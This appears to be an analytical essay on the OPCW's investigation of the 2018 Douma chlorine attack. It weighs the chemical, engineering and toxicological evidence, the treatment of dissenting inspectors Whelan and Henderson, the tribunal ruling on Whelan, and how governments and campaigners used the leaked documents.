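Aaron Maté makes the most detailed criticism of this argument in *Aaron Mate at UN*, the text of a speech he gave to Security Council members in March 2023. Maté is a journalist at The Grayzone, a website that has championed the dissenting inspectors. He objected that the tetrachlorophenol at Location 2 came from a single piece of concrete collected by an unnamed third party. The OPCW had received the concrete by July 2018 but left it out of the Final Report's sample list. Maté also quoted an OPCW rule against accepting samples that have been outside its custody, and noted that the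 inspectors had taken their own concrete sample from the same room.

These are fair objections. The third party collected the piece on 8 April 2018, when rebels still held Douma. The IIT says it could reconstruct the chain of custody but does not say who was in it, so readers cannot rule out that somebody with an interest in the result handled the sample first.

However, Maté is wrong to suggest that the argument depends on this one sample. At Location 4, a laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in a pillow cover that the inspectors had taken from the bed. That result was in the June 2018 table, long before the dispute became public. The IIT also found tetrachlorophenol in paint chips from the bedroom wall.

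Maté's other objection is harder to answer. The FFM also found tetrachlorophenol in the tunnel leading to the hospital, and the OPCW did not treat it as evidence of chlorine there. Chlorine could have drifted in, since the entrance was about 50 metres from Location 2 and witnesses reported a yellow-green cloud nearby. But the dust in the tunnel also contained three insecticides and a herbicide, and the FFM does not list pentachlorophenol among its findings there. So either chlorine reached the tunnel, or tetrachlorophenol can occur without pentachlorophenol for some other reason. The second possibility would weaken the IIT's case against pesticides, but its chemistry chapter does not discuss the tunnel.

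Without the tetrachlorophenol, the conifer wood is the best evidence. Inspectors took wood from a water-tank support in the basement of Location 2 and from under the cylinder at Location 4, and both pieces contained bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. According to the IIT, chlorine gas is the only single chemical that produces both compounds. To fake this, somebody would have had to treat the wood with hydrochloric acid and bleach, rinsing it thoroughly in between.

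The IIT adds that even scientists did not generally know about this combination in April 2018, so a forger would have had no reason to create it. This is a good argument against forgery, but it also means that chemists had little earlier research to help them interpret the combination. They learned about it largely through the Douma investigation.

A forger would also have needed to put stronger bleach near the crater and weaker bleach further away, treat the copper wire on the ceiling, and guess which objects the inspectors would sample. At Location 4, soaking the bedding in bleach would probably have washed out most of the chlorinated phenols. These problems make the bleach explanation very unlikely.

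The chemical evidence does not rule out a simpler kind of staging, in which somebody carried a full cylinder upstairs and opened it. The evidence against this is the damage to the roofs and cylinders.

### Could gas on the roof have killed people downstairs?

In 2019 Russia asked how a cylinder of chlorine could have killed so many people, most of them on the first and second floors. It said the cylinder held 60 to 70 kilograms and the gas had escaped through a three-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated space at the top of the building. The OPCW answered that the FFM had not established any correlation between the number of deaths and the quantity of chemical. To do so, the FFM would have needed to know the layout and condition of the building, how the air moved and how many people were inside.

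A rough calculation shows that there was enough chlorine to kill. At the temperature that evening, 65 kilograms of chlorine makes about 22 cubic metres of pure gas, which could bring 22,000 cubic metres of air to 1,000 parts per million (ppm). If the building contained 4,500 cubic metres of air, a figure chosen for illustration, and only a fifth of the gas got inside, the average concentration would be about 1,000 ppm. The IIT says people die within minutes above 400 ppm. Whether the air indoors became lethal therefore depends on how much of the gas got in and how quickly.

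In both of the IIT's computer models, the gas poured through the hole in the terrace, down through the building and out of the doors and windows at street level. People in the third-floor apartments almost certainly could not have escaped after about 20 seconds, nor could people on the second floor after about 60. The gas reached lethal concentrations on every floor within three minutes. An hour later, it had almost gone, except at the entrance, where the remaining concentration was no longer lethal.

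That roughly matches what rescuers told the FFM. They reached the building shortly after 21:00, more than an hour after the attack, and the smell on the ground floor and in the basement was so strong that they could stay only a few minutes.

The models also help explain why so many people died within a few metres of fresher air, a question raised in Whelan's draft. People who climbed the stairs to escape the gas, as local advice recommended, would have met higher concentrations of chlorine, which was already filling the staircase.

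But the models assume that chlorine entered through the crater, and they show only that it could have killed people throughout the building. The OPCW's description of the models is also unclear. The OPCW says in one paragraph that the modellers took account of variations in how full the cylinder was, and in the next that every simulation released the same amount at the same rate. It does not give the amount or the rate, so other modellers cannot repeat the work exactly.

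### The German toxicologists and the foam

Many of the dead had white foam around their mouths and noses. Three days after the attack, Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who sat on an OPCW advisory board, told *The Washington Post* that the images looked much more like nerve agent than chlorine. He said victims of chlorine usually manage to get out, whereas these people seemed to have dropped dead where they were. Maté quotes the interview, which Hay gave before any laboratory had tested samples. The laboratories later found no nerve agent, even in survivors' blood.

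OPCW staff consulted four German military toxicologists in June 2018 and showed them photographs and videos. According to Maté, who bases his account on leaked documents, the toxicologists saw no correlation between the symptoms and chlorine. The head of the OPCW's laboratory, who was not one of the known dissenters, wrote in an email that one of the toxicologists had raised "the possibility of a staged attack" because "the circumstances of death for the victims do not match chlorine".

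According to Maté (2026), they were troubled that the victims lay in piles in the middle of two rooms, had not escaped, had foamed quickly and heavily, and had apparently died at once.

The piles of bodies are weak evidence. The FFM analysed videos from inside the building that it estimated were filmed 13 to 16 hours after the attack, and noted that in one of them many of the bodies seemed to have been moved into one room. The dispersion models may explain why the victims did not escape. The remaining evidence is the foam, which even the FFM found unusual. It wrote that the foam looked like the result of pulmonary oedema, in which fluid fills the lungs, but was in several cases "much more profound and seemingly persistent".

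The IIT attributes the foam to acids that form when chlorine reacts with moisture in the body. It cites medical literature, including a description of frothy fluid in the windpipe and airways of people killed by chlorine. It also says that breathing problems begin abruptly above 50 ppm. So foam after chlorine exposure is plausible. But the IIT does not explain why there was so much foam, or mention that other toxicologists had considered it incompatible with chlorine.

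The IIT's own toxicologist concluded that the accounts of victims and medical staff were consistent with a rapid release of a large dose of chlorine. Maté argues that the IIT had limited this expert to witness accounts and that the expert never addressed the foaming in the videos. The report's text contradicts the first part and mostly supports the second:

- According to the IIT, the toxicologist assessed videos and photographs as well as witness accounts.
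- The statement that chlorine causes foam is the IIT's own, and nowhere does the report attribute it to the toxicologist.
- Foam does come up where the report discusses the toxicologist's views on dust. Dust, it says, was unlikely to have directly caused the foam-like secretions.

The remark about dust addresses a real rival explanation for the deaths, although Maté dismisses it as irrelevant because nobody had accused Syria of dropping a "dust bomb". Medical staff had told the FFM that heavy shelling killed many people that day by suffocating them with dust and smoke, so it was reasonable to ask whether dust could produce the same signs. The IIT's discussion leaves out smoke, which those witnesses had also blamed.

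The IIT should have been more cautious about two other signs. It lists miosis, or pinpoint pupils, among the signs in the images. Miosis is typical of nerve agents, and the IIT does not explain how chlorine would cause it. The FFM had noted no pinpoint pupils in the videos from Location 2, partly because the videos were of poor quality, so the IIT may have been mistaken. The IIT also attributes the victims' clouded eyes to chlorine burns, although corneas cloud naturally in the hours after death.

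The foam is a problem for the staging hypothesis too. Any cause of death other than chlorine would have to explain why dozens of men, women and children had foam at the mouth and no visible wounds. The IIT considered whether someone had brought in bodies from elsewhere. The bodies that rescuers carried out the next morning were stiff, so the IIT inferred that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That timing fits a chlorine attack in the evening, but also deaths in that evening's bombing. No one has identified another cause that explains the foam better and also accounts for the chlorine in the building.

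The German advice is therefore a good reason to be less certain about the cause of death, but it doesn't outweigh the combined evidence of chlorinated wood, corroded copper, reports of a chlorine smell and people dying under a ruptured cylinder. The IIT concedes that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine, and that its conclusion depends on combining them with the other evidence.

### Should the OPCW have disclosed the advice?

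Even if the OPCW was right about chlorine, it could still have been wrong to leave experts' disagreement out of the Final Report. Readers needed to know about that disagreement to judge how confident the investigators should have been.

The Final Report says that the FFM consulted five toxicologists, one of them also a medical doctor. Maté says these were different people from the Germans, whom the FFM had consulted earlier. He also points out that the report's timeline of the mission omits the trip to Germany.

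The omission came up again when Whelan challenged his punishment at the ILOAT, the tribunal that hears such staff disputes. As Maté quotes it, the OPCW told the tribunal that Whelan's letters to the Director-General contained detailed information from toxicology experts, which was classed as Highly Protected and "was not included in the Final Report which was publicly released". Maté calls this an admission that the OPCW had censored a finding that ruled out chlorine. The quoted words confirm only that information from toxicologists existed and that the OPCW left it out, not what the toxicologists had concluded or why the OPCW omitted it.

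It is reasonable to treat the Germans' view as preliminary, since they gave it early and mainly from images. The FFM later interviewed more witnesses, received a second batch of laboratory results and commissioned the engineering studies. Investigators often replace a preliminary opinion with a later one, and few reports list every conversation with an expert.

But the German toxicologists' advice addressed the central question of how 43 people had died, and Whelan's team had considered it important enough to put in their draft. Confidentiality is a poor excuse for omitting it entirely. The OPCW disclosed that it had consulted five other toxicologists without naming them or their employers, and it could have done the same for the Germans. It could then have added that some experts considered the signs inconsistent with chlorine.

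The OPCW's Final Report also did not indicate which witnesses had said what, or where. In the June 2018 text, the OPCW had reported that "two broad and distinct narratives" emerged from the interviews, one from witnesses in Damascus and the other from those in a neighbouring country. In the Final Report, it merged all 39 interviews into what it called a composite summary. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a critical review, objects to this merging in its abstract and also says that the FFM considered no competing explanation. The claim about competing explanations goes too far, because the FFM did consider an explosion at Location 2 and looked for signs of bleach. The objection to the merging is justified, because readers could not give different weight to witnesses who denied a chemical attack while the Syrian government could reach them and to witnesses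 abroad, who had their own loyalties.

The OPCW also did not publish what the five later toxicologists said. The Final Report says only that it was "not currently possible" to link the symptoms precisely to a specific chemical. That wording is consistent with the five thinking chlorine likely but unproven, disagreeing among themselves, or sharing the Germans' doubts. If they disagreed with the Germans, publishing a summary of their reasons would have been the OPCW's best reply to Whelan.

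## How did the OPCW treat the inspectors who disagreed?

In June 2018 OPCW managers withdrew a report because Whelan objected to it. After that, they treated both Whelan and Henderson worse. They assigned the Final Report to a small team that included neither man, gave neither a technical answer to his objections, and in 2020 censured both for breaching confidentiality. The evidence that Henderson broke the rules is strong, but the published case against Whelan is weaker. An international tribunal later set aside Whelan's punishment because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges.

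### Whelan's protest

Whelan, an Irish chemist, joined the OPCW in 1998, became a team leader, left in 2011 and returned in 2015 on a three-year contract. Douma was his first assignment with the FFM. He had not done the training for field deployment, so he stayed at the OPCW's command post in Damascus, where by his own account he ran the mission's scientific planning. He was also the mission's confidentiality officer, according to al-bab's *Alex the Whistleblower*. He accused the team leader, Sami Barrek, of planning badly, keeping information to himself and not tolerating alternative hypotheses.

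It is unclear how far Whelan's 115-page draft of the Interim Report reflected the team's view. Maté writes that Whelan's peers and the team leader had approved it. Whelan said he had worked on it "independently, with some input from team members". Henderson contributed two sections, and leaked emails show that other colleagues also pressed for cautious wording. But the managers who shortened the draft were not necessarily overruling a view the team had agreed on.

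When Whelan saw their 34-page version, he emailed Bob Fairweather, then the Director-General's chief of cabinet, to complain that leaving out some facts and keeping others had introduced "an unintended bias". His supporters later described the text as doctored. Whelan did not accuse anybody of bad faith at that point in 2018, though he may have been being tactful.

In early July the team argued by email over a new version. One member objected that the phrase "possible trajectories" implied the cylinders had flown through the air, and Barrek seems to have accepted the objection. Four staff, including Henderson, persuaded him to say that the chlorinated compounds were present only at trace levels, but he removed that statement a day before publication. The cautious inspectors won some of these arguments and lost others, as happens with most jointly written reports.

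A more troubling episode took place on 5 July 2018, the day before the Interim Report came out. Whelan, speaking under the pseudonym "Alex", said that three US officials visited the OPCW and urged the inspectors to accept that Syria had carried out a gas attack. *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers* (2020), a Grayzone article reprinted by the Ron Paul Institute, reports that Henderson later confirmed he had been at the meeting. The Convention forbids governments to try to influence the inspectors, so if the two men described the meeting accurately, it should not have happened. The meeting had no visible effect on the Interim Report, which blamed nobody and reached no conclusion on chlorine.

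The OPCW says Whelan confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed on the published Interim Report. That is a fair answer to the claim that the OPCW forced that text on him, but not to his later complaint, because the Interim Report left open the questions that the OPCW decided in the Final Report.

### The core team

After July 2018 a "core team" took over the investigation. Henderson says only one member, a paramedic, had been to Douma, and that the rest had worked in the neighbouring country where the FFM interviewed witnesses. Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia (2020), summarised in *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General* a statement in which Henderson said management had in effect dismissed the Douma inspectors from the case. In a March 2019 memo, Henderson claimed that about 20 inspectors shared his concerns. Few of them have spoken publicly,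 so outsiders cannot check the number.

The OPCW had a reason to keep the group small, since governments were eager to learn what the Final Report would say and Russian officers had recently tried to break into the organisation's wifi. But the restriction also prevented people who had measured the holes and handled the cylinders from correcting mistakes in the draft. In February 2019 Henderson asked whether the on-site inspectors would get a chance to review it, but he never got one.

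Whelan's exclusion began while he still worked at the OPCW. In mid-July 2018 governments sent Barrek questions about the Interim Report, and Barrek would not show Whelan the questions or his answers. The OPCW later told the ILOAT that Whelan had finished handing over his Douma material on 12 July but still came to the office every day demanding to see the questions and answers. Whelan says he asked once. He also quotes a letter in which Arias, the Director-General, told him he had remained part of the team until he completed the handover "by 3 August 2018". If so, the OPCW's argument to the tribunal contradicted its own Director-General, and Whelan, the report's main drafter, was still on the team when Barrek withheld the questions from him.

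Whelan's last task was to write up the June meeting with the German toxicologists. Nobody had taken minutes, so on 20 August he wrote a summary from memory and notes and sent it to the three colleagues who had attended. Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW's laboratory, replied that the draft gave too much weight to the idea of staging, since the experts had seen only open-source photos and videos. Whelan softened the wording but pointed out that the OPCW staff had also told the experts about the symptoms and how quickly witnesses said they began. The exchange looks like ordinary scientific correspondence, but it is worrying that a formal record of expert advice on 43 deaths depended on a man who was about to leave.

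He left at the end of August, when his contract expired. The OPCW normally employs people for no more than seven years, to keep expertise fresh and spread jobs among countries. As a result, an inspector can easily leave before a report he worked on comes out, and he then has no right to see the draft or discuss the confidential evidence behind it.

### Henderson's parallel study

Henderson, a South African, was one of the OPCW's first inspection team leaders in 1997. In the spring of 2018 he was its liaison officer in Damascus, where he helped the FFM. His critics and supporters disagree about almost everything he did next. The table compares the findings of the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) with his and his supporters' replies.

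| Question | The OPCW's inquiry | Henderson and his supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Did he belong to the FFM? | No. The mandates for its deployments do not list him, and he had a minor supporting role | He went on five Douma deployments and led a sub-team on three |
| How senior was he? | A former team leader whom the OPCW rehired at a lower level in 2016 | OPCW documents still called him an inspection team leader in February 2018 |
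| Did he have permission for the study? | The FFM's leader told him not to contact outsiders. He did so anyway, then misled a senior official to get written authorisation | The Director of Inspectorate approved it, and the chief of cabinet saw no reason why "both studies can't be done" |
| What did he give the university? | A USB drive that included Highly Protected documents and images | Only open-source material |
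| Which colleagues saw his results? | At least seven with no need to know | People with relevant expertise, as a form of peer review |

Both sides are probably right about whether Henderson was a member of the team, each by its own definition. He was not on the official list, and in July 2018 Barrek complained in an email that people who were not on it should stay out of the Douma work. But by the inquiry's own account, Henderson was given the job of listing the Highly Protected information on the cylinders and working out what further studies would need. This is hard to reconcile with "a minor supporting role", and a colleague protested at the time that it was "patently untrue" to say he had not been part of the team.

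The dispute over permission is harder to settle. al-bab's *The Douma chemical weapons investigation and the role of Ian Henderson* reports an understanding that the OPCW paid two universities for their help, which would be odd if the whole project had been secret. According to the inquiry, a senior official signed an authorisation without knowing about Barrek's instruction, which could explain a payment. The official's own account would help, but the OPCW has not published it.

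The OPCW's case against Henderson is strongest on his handling of files. Investigators found Highly Protected material on the USB drive. Henderson had met the professors twice while on leave and sent them drafts from a personal Gmail account. The professors said they had dealt with nobody else at the OPCW. Any organisation that keeps witnesses' names in its files would have to treat this as serious, even if the drive held only engineering data. The professors completed a report on only one of the two cylinders, although Henderson's assessment drew a conclusion about both.

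Henderson received his results in late January 2019, a month after the FFM's three outside experts had submitted theirs. He wrote a summary, collected comments and tried to give it to the FFM in mid-February. By Henderson's account, Barrek said he had instructions not to accept it. On 28 February, the day before publication, Henderson left the document at the OPCW's registry and emailed his managers to say where it was.

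Sebastien Braha, by then chief of cabinet, ordered staff to take Henderson's assessment out of the registry and "remove all traces" of its delivery or storage there. According to Al-bab, the registry was not meant for unofficial reports, and the order applied to the registry, not to every copy. Out of context, the wording sounds like an order to destroy evidence, but later events support Al-bab's explanation. The FFM kept a copy, and Arias had Henderson advised to submit his assessment to the IIT, which met him on 12 March and also took a copy.

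Arias explained his decision in the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019), saying that the document "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the FFM's mandate. This was a weak reason for leaving it out of the Final Report. Whether a cylinder fell or somebody carried it upstairs is a physical question, although either answer hints at who was responsible. The FFM had itself addressed that question by reporting that the damage was consistent with a fall.

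Arias also said that the FFM had examined and weighed the information in Henderson's document. If the FFM's leader had refused the finished assessment and Henderson had deposited it the day before publication, the FFM could hardly have studied it closely. Arias may have meant the measurements and photographs behind the assessment, which the FFM did have.

Henderson then asked to meet the core team and the three experts to compare their data, methods and results, but managers refused. He says one of them warned him of "consequences" if he tried to go over that manager's head to Arias, and that others sympathised but told him that raising the matter would "play into the Russian narrative". Consortium News' *OPCW Execs Praised Whistleblower & Criticized Syria Cover-up, Leaks Reveal* (2020) describes leaked correspondence in which a director voiced the same fear. Both accounts reached the public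 through The Grayzone, so they are not fully independent. But the fear is believable, because Russia was already attacking the Final Report and would have used an admission of internal disagreement.

Henderson also sent a dossier to the acting head of the OPCW's internal oversight office, who rejected it. In a memo to Arias on 14 March, Henderson said he had no interest in the political outcome and would "humbly apologise" if he was wrong. On 13 May the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics who doubted the attack, published Henderson's assessment. Two days later the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted from the building, shortly before his contract was due to end.

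### Whelan's letters to the Director-General

Whelan wrote to Arias in March 2019, soon after the Final Report came out, and again in April. He complained mainly that the report omitted the German toxicologists' advice and how low the concentrations of chlorinated compounds were. Arias had taken office in July 2018, after the argument over the Interim Report, and Whelan suspected that Arias's staff had withheld information from him. Whelan says he wrote the first letter to report improper conduct, whether or not there had been a chemical attack.

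Whelan also asked a senior director to arrange a private meeting with Arias and offered to fly to the Netherlands for it. The chief of cabinet replied that protocol made this difficult, but that Whelan could write again and might get a meeting, depending on what he wrote. Whelan objects that this official had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria over Douma. This created an apparent conflict of interest, since a finding that there had been no chemical attack would have embarrassed France. It is not evidence that the official interfered, and Arias did eventually reply.

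The reply, dated 7 June 2019, reminded Whelan of his obligations under his secrecy agreement and added, "I trust you will fulfill them." Whelan took this as a veiled warning. The reply came less than four weeks after Henderson's assessment leaked, so Arias had good reason to mention secrecy. But Whelan says the letter addressed none of his concerns.

In August 2019 Whelan tried again by emailing two officials who had gone to Germany with him. He wrote that they had a "professional and moral obligation" to make sure Arias understood the problem. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The same day, the OPCW notified Whelan that he was a suspect in the leak.

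The leak inquiry had begun the month before, and telling staff not to talk to a suspect can be a sensible precaution. But Whelan had written about toxicology, and he says nobody at the OPCW ever discussed it with him. He learned of the instruction only because the OPCW later submitted the correspondence to the tribunal in its defence.

### The confidentiality inquiry

Deputy Director-General Odette Melono led the inquiry with two investigators from outside the OPCW, she told member governments in *Opening remarks OPCW Deputy Director-General Ms Odette Melono briefing states* (Melono, 2020). From July 2019 to February 2020, they interviewed 29 current staff, former staff and outsiders, and reviewed emails and other electronic records. The inquiry covered whether anyone had breached confidentiality in connection with Henderson's assessment, but not whether he and Whelan were right about Douma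 or whether managers had dealt with them properly.

Neither man cooperated with the investigators. Henderson admitted distributing his assessment but would not name the recipients. Whelan would review the draft findings only on conditions that the OPCW rejected as contrary to its procedures. This makes it harder for them to complain that the investigators heard only one side.

The inquiry found that Henderson had disclosed confidential information to people who did not need it, had created a clear risk of further disclosure and had not acted with integrity. It said Whelan had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left, including some with no need to know it. It also noted that he had known about Henderson's assessment before it leaked. A month before the leak, he had pointed a staff member to a critical article on the website that later published the assessment.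 This was suspicious, but the investigators found insufficient evidence that either man had sent the document to the website.

Despite this, the inquiry judged the two men's breaches together. It said in one paragraph that outsiders had used Henderson's assessment to question the OPCW's competence, and that the "deliberate and premeditated" breaches by both inspectors were "therefore" serious. That reasoning fits Henderson, who wrote the assessment and gave drafts to outsiders, but it fits Whelan badly because the inquiry had just said it could not show that he leaked the assessment.

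The OPCW also treated Whelan's attempts to complain as evidence against him. The inquiry cited a letter to Arias, the Director-General, and the August email as signs that he wanted to keep influencing the investigation. According to Maté, sending the two letters was one of the charges. The Director-General is the person who can authorise disclosure of confidential information, so writing to him about it seems a minor breach at worst. The OPCW may have objected to Highly Protected details being sent outside its secure network, but the inquiry's report does not explain this.

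In October 2019, Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented internal material on the investigation to an invited panel in Brussels. This looks much more like a breach, but the inquiry's published findings do not mention it.

When Arias briefed governments on the inquiry's results, he said, "Inspectors A and B are not whistleblowers." He said they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and he called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", although the inquiry had not tested those conclusions.

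Arias was right that neither man had seen all the evidence. But this was partly because the OPCW had left them out of the core team, and Henderson had asked for a meeting where he could see the rest.

Henderson had told a UN meeting two weeks earlier that he was not a whistleblower and held the OPCW in the highest regard. But in everyday English, a whistleblower is someone who reports suspected wrongdoing, even if they turn out to be mistaken. Whelan's letters make him a whistleblower in this sense, even if chlorine killed everyone at Location 2.

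The report used the labels "Inspector A" and "Inspector B" to protect the men's identities, but it gave the months when each man started and left each job. *New OPCW whistleblower slams 'abhorrent mistreatment' of Douma investigators* reports that Inspector B complained to Arias that his public statements contained "so many obvious clues". It also quotes an anonymous official who claimed to be one of many people "frightened into silence". The official gave no details of any threat, so this is weak evidence of intimidation, but colleagues who had watched the inquiry would have had a reason to keep quiet even without a threat.

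### The tribunal's judgment

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him for life from working there. He appealed to the ILOAT, which ruled in his favour in Judgment No. 5122, issued around the end of 2025. The ruling got little attention until 30 April 2026, when Maté published an article by Whelan about it.

According to Almassian in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process before punishing him. It awarded him 20,000 euros in moral damages, which compensate for non-financial harm, and 2,000 euros in costs. He had initially sought 350,000 euros. The tribunal did not decide whether there had been a chemical attack in Douma or whether the FFM had handled the evidence correctly.

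Whelan concedes that the ruling corrected only "a single wrongdoing", but he sees the case as a wider vindication because, he argues, the OPCW's own submissions confirmed the rest of what the inspectors had said. In his view, the submissions show that the OPCW withheld critical evidence, accused dissenters unfairly and refused to engage with them.

Brian Whitaker, who runs al-bab and has long criticised the dissenters' supporters, thinks the case shows much less. In al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right*, he writes that the case concerned disciplinary procedure and had nothing to do with the truth of Whelan's claims. He also says the tribunal seems to have wanted the inquiry report withdrawn because of procedural flaws rather than errors in its conclusions, and that the report was still on the OPCW's website when he wrote. Maté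 says only that the OPCW had to withdraw the decision against Whelan, which may not be the same thing as the report.

Whitaker is right about what the tribunal decided. An employer can treat someone unfairly even when that person broke the rules, and the ruling gives no reason to change one's mind about the cylinders or the chlorine. But he understates the procedural failure. The OPCW asks the world to trust that it treats people fairly when they cannot see the evidence against them, yet it failed to properly tell one of its own former inspectors what he was accused of.

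Some of Whelan's wider claims are better supported than others. The "not engage" instruction, which became known only through the litigation, is good evidence that managers had stopped listening to him by August 2019. The omission of the toxicologists' advice is also established. Neither proves his allegation that a few senior officials were serving outside powers. The strongest evidence for that is still the two inspectors' account of the American visit.

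### Where could a dissenter have gone?

Arias told governments in 2019 that the FFM had discussed and considered diverse views, but the Final Report did not mention any disagreement. The FFM could have briefly noted that one engineering assessment had found the damage inconsistent with an air drop, and explained why the FFM disagreed. If that was too sensitive to publish, the FFM could have informed the States Parties in a classified annex.

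Russia and Syria would have quoted the dissent in such a note and ignored the reply, and a rule that let anyone attach an objection could delay every report. But the dissent became public ten weeks later anyway, without a reply. Writing the note would also have forced the FFM to explain in 2019 why Henderson's simulations did not rule out an air drop. The IIT gave that explanation only in 2023.

The inspectors also lacked a safe way to complain. Between them they approached the team leader, the chief of cabinet, other directors, the internal oversight office and the Director-General. Most of these people had either made the disputed decisions or reported to someone who had. The oversight office might have been independent enough, but Henderson says it turned him down, and Whelan was by then a former employee whose contact with staff the OPCW treated as misconduct. A protected channel would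 have let Whelan describe confidential evidence to a named official without risking punishment. It would not have excused Henderson's USB drive or the presentation in Brussels, but the OPCW could have made a stronger case for punishing those acts if the two men had first had a safe way to complain.

An outside reviewer with access to the classified files would probably have helped most. Secrecy did not rule this out, because the OPCW let outside investigators examine emails and Highly Protected material for the leak inquiry. The OPCW could have given an engineer and a toxicologist the same access in March 2019 and asked them to compare Henderson's calculations with those of the three experts, and Whelan's minutes with the later medical advice.

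Russia proposed instead that everyone who had worked on the case brief the Executive Council. The United States and its allies opposed this, and according to Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, they compared it to a Stalinist trial with "intimidation and cross-examination". The comparison was overblown, but they had a point, because inspectors would have had to defend their work in front of the accused government and its main ally. A reviewer could have questioned them in private.

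The OPCW said at the end of the inquiry report that it would give all staff more confidentiality training and make them confirm every year that they understood their duties. It was also reviewing its confidentiality rules, comparing them with those of six other international organisations, and considering whether to add further secrecy obligations to its code of conduct. None of these remedies dealt with how to record a disagreement or who should examine one.

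## How were the leaks used against the OPCW, and with what effect?

The leaked documents were good evidence that OPCW managers had handled disagreement badly. Campaigners and governments went much further, using them to argue that rebels had staged the attack, that nobody should trust any OPCW finding on Syria, and that the IIT should not exist. But nearly all the governments making these arguments had opposed the IIT before the leaks, and they lost support in later votes, where the clearest shift was towards abstention.

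### From one leaked assessment to a campaign

The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published Henderson's assessment on 13 May 2019. Henderson had written only that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. The World Socialist Web Site's *Leaked OPCW engineering report* (2019) quotes the Working Group's conclusion that the evidence as a whole proved staging "beyond reasonable doubt", and that the staging had entailed "mass murder of at least 35 civilians to provide the bodies". Henderson's document was about two cylinders and two holes, and contained no evidence that rebels had killed anyone.

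Three days after the leak, the OPCW said that the FFM had weighed all the information and that it was investigating the unauthorised release. It would not discuss individual staff or give interviews. Al-bab, which reprinted the statement, reports that the press office had also told the Working Group that Henderson "has never been a member of the FFM". These responses did not explain why the FFM's experts had reached the opposite conclusion from Henderson, and they left his 15-page document largely unanswered.

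Whelan spoke to a sympathetic panel in Brussels on 15 October 2019. The panel had been invited by the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers and has close links to WikiLeaks. Its members included the editor-in-chief of WikiLeaks, a retired British general and Richard Falk, an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton. The panel heard from one inspector and from nobody who could speak for the Final Report. In the Courage Foundation's *Panel Criticizes 'Unacceptable Practices' in the OPCW's investigation*, the panel said that key information "was suppressed, ostensibly to favor a preordained conclusion".

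For about a month, the public knew the contents of Whelan's documents only from the panel's description. During that time, according to al-bab, reports quoted "Alex" as saying that the first draft had described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". WikiLeaks then published the draft, which listed a non-chemical incident as one of two possible explanations for the deaths and reached no conclusion about which was correct.

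WikiLeaks released its first document in late November and nine more over the next few weeks. The OPCW's annual Conference met on 25 November. A week earlier, all member states had received an open letter from the panel and 16 other prominent people, among them Noam Chomsky, the film director Oliver Stone and George Carey, a former Archbishop of Canterbury. Several delegations brought up the letter in the closing debate, according to McLeish's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*. Arias told the Conference that he stood by the FFM's conclusions.

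On 20 January 2020 Russia convened an informal meeting of Security Council members. Henderson's written statement, which Nebenzia later had the UN circulate, included a new allegation about pressure on the team. Henderson alleged that during the 2018 arguments over the Interim Report, a colleague acting as mediator had told him that the "first floor", meaning the Director-General's office, wanted the team "to make it sound like we found something". He offered to name the colleague in the man's presence. If his account is accurate, somebody was pressing scientists to overstate their results, but the account rests on Henderson's word alone.

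Maxim Grigoriev, the head of a Russian foundation, spoke at the same meeting. He said that interviews with more than 300 residents and hospital witnesses provided undisputable proof that nobody had used chemical weapons in Douma. The Syrian government controlled the city when he collected these accounts, and medics from Douma have since said that its security services forced them to deny the attack. Henderson had asked for a technical discussion and accepted that he might be wrong. By inviting both men, Russia presented Henderson's limited complaint alongside Grigoriev's much broader and weaker claim.

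### Four arguments that need separate answers

| Argument | Who made it | What the leaks contributed | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OPCW was wrong about Douma | Syria, Russia, the Working Group | Henderson's calculations and the German toxicologists' advice | The physical and chemical evidence fits an air drop better than staging |
| The OPCW ran the investigation improperly | Henderson, Whelan, Bustani, the Courage Foundation panel | Drafts, emails and the order to remove Henderson's document from the registry | The FFM did much of its work after the leaked drafts, and neither inspector saw all of it |
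| The OPCW's other findings on Syria are unreliable too | Syria, Russia, the Working Group | Nothing direct | A separate UN-backed body checked many of the earlier findings |
| The IIT has no lawful mandate | Russia, Iran, Syria | Nothing | The treaty lets the Conference oversee implementation and review compliance |

These arguments do not depend on one another. Managers can mistreat an inspector who is wrong, and a team with a doubtful mandate can still identify the right helicopter. The treatment of Whelan and the missing toxicology advice partly justify the complaint about process, but they aren't enough to establish any of the other three arguments.

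Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, combined separate complaints in his speech to the January meeting. He began with the Douma leaks, then called the IIT a breach of the Convention and the FFM's reports on Ltamenah and Saraqib "dubious". He complained that managers had excluded the inspectors who visited the site in Douma, whereas he objected to the other two reports because inspectors had never gone to Ltamenah or Saraqib and had relied on the opposition and Western-funded groups. The second complaint is a reasonable worry about remote investigations, but critics had raised it long before Henderson's assessment leaked, and the Douma documents add nothing to it.

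Bashar Jaafari, Syria's ambassador to the UN, said his country had never used chemical weapons and that the leaks proved a deliberate manipulation of evidence. But even if the OPCW had invented the whole Douma attack, Syria would not have been cleared of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, for which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had held it responsible in 2017.

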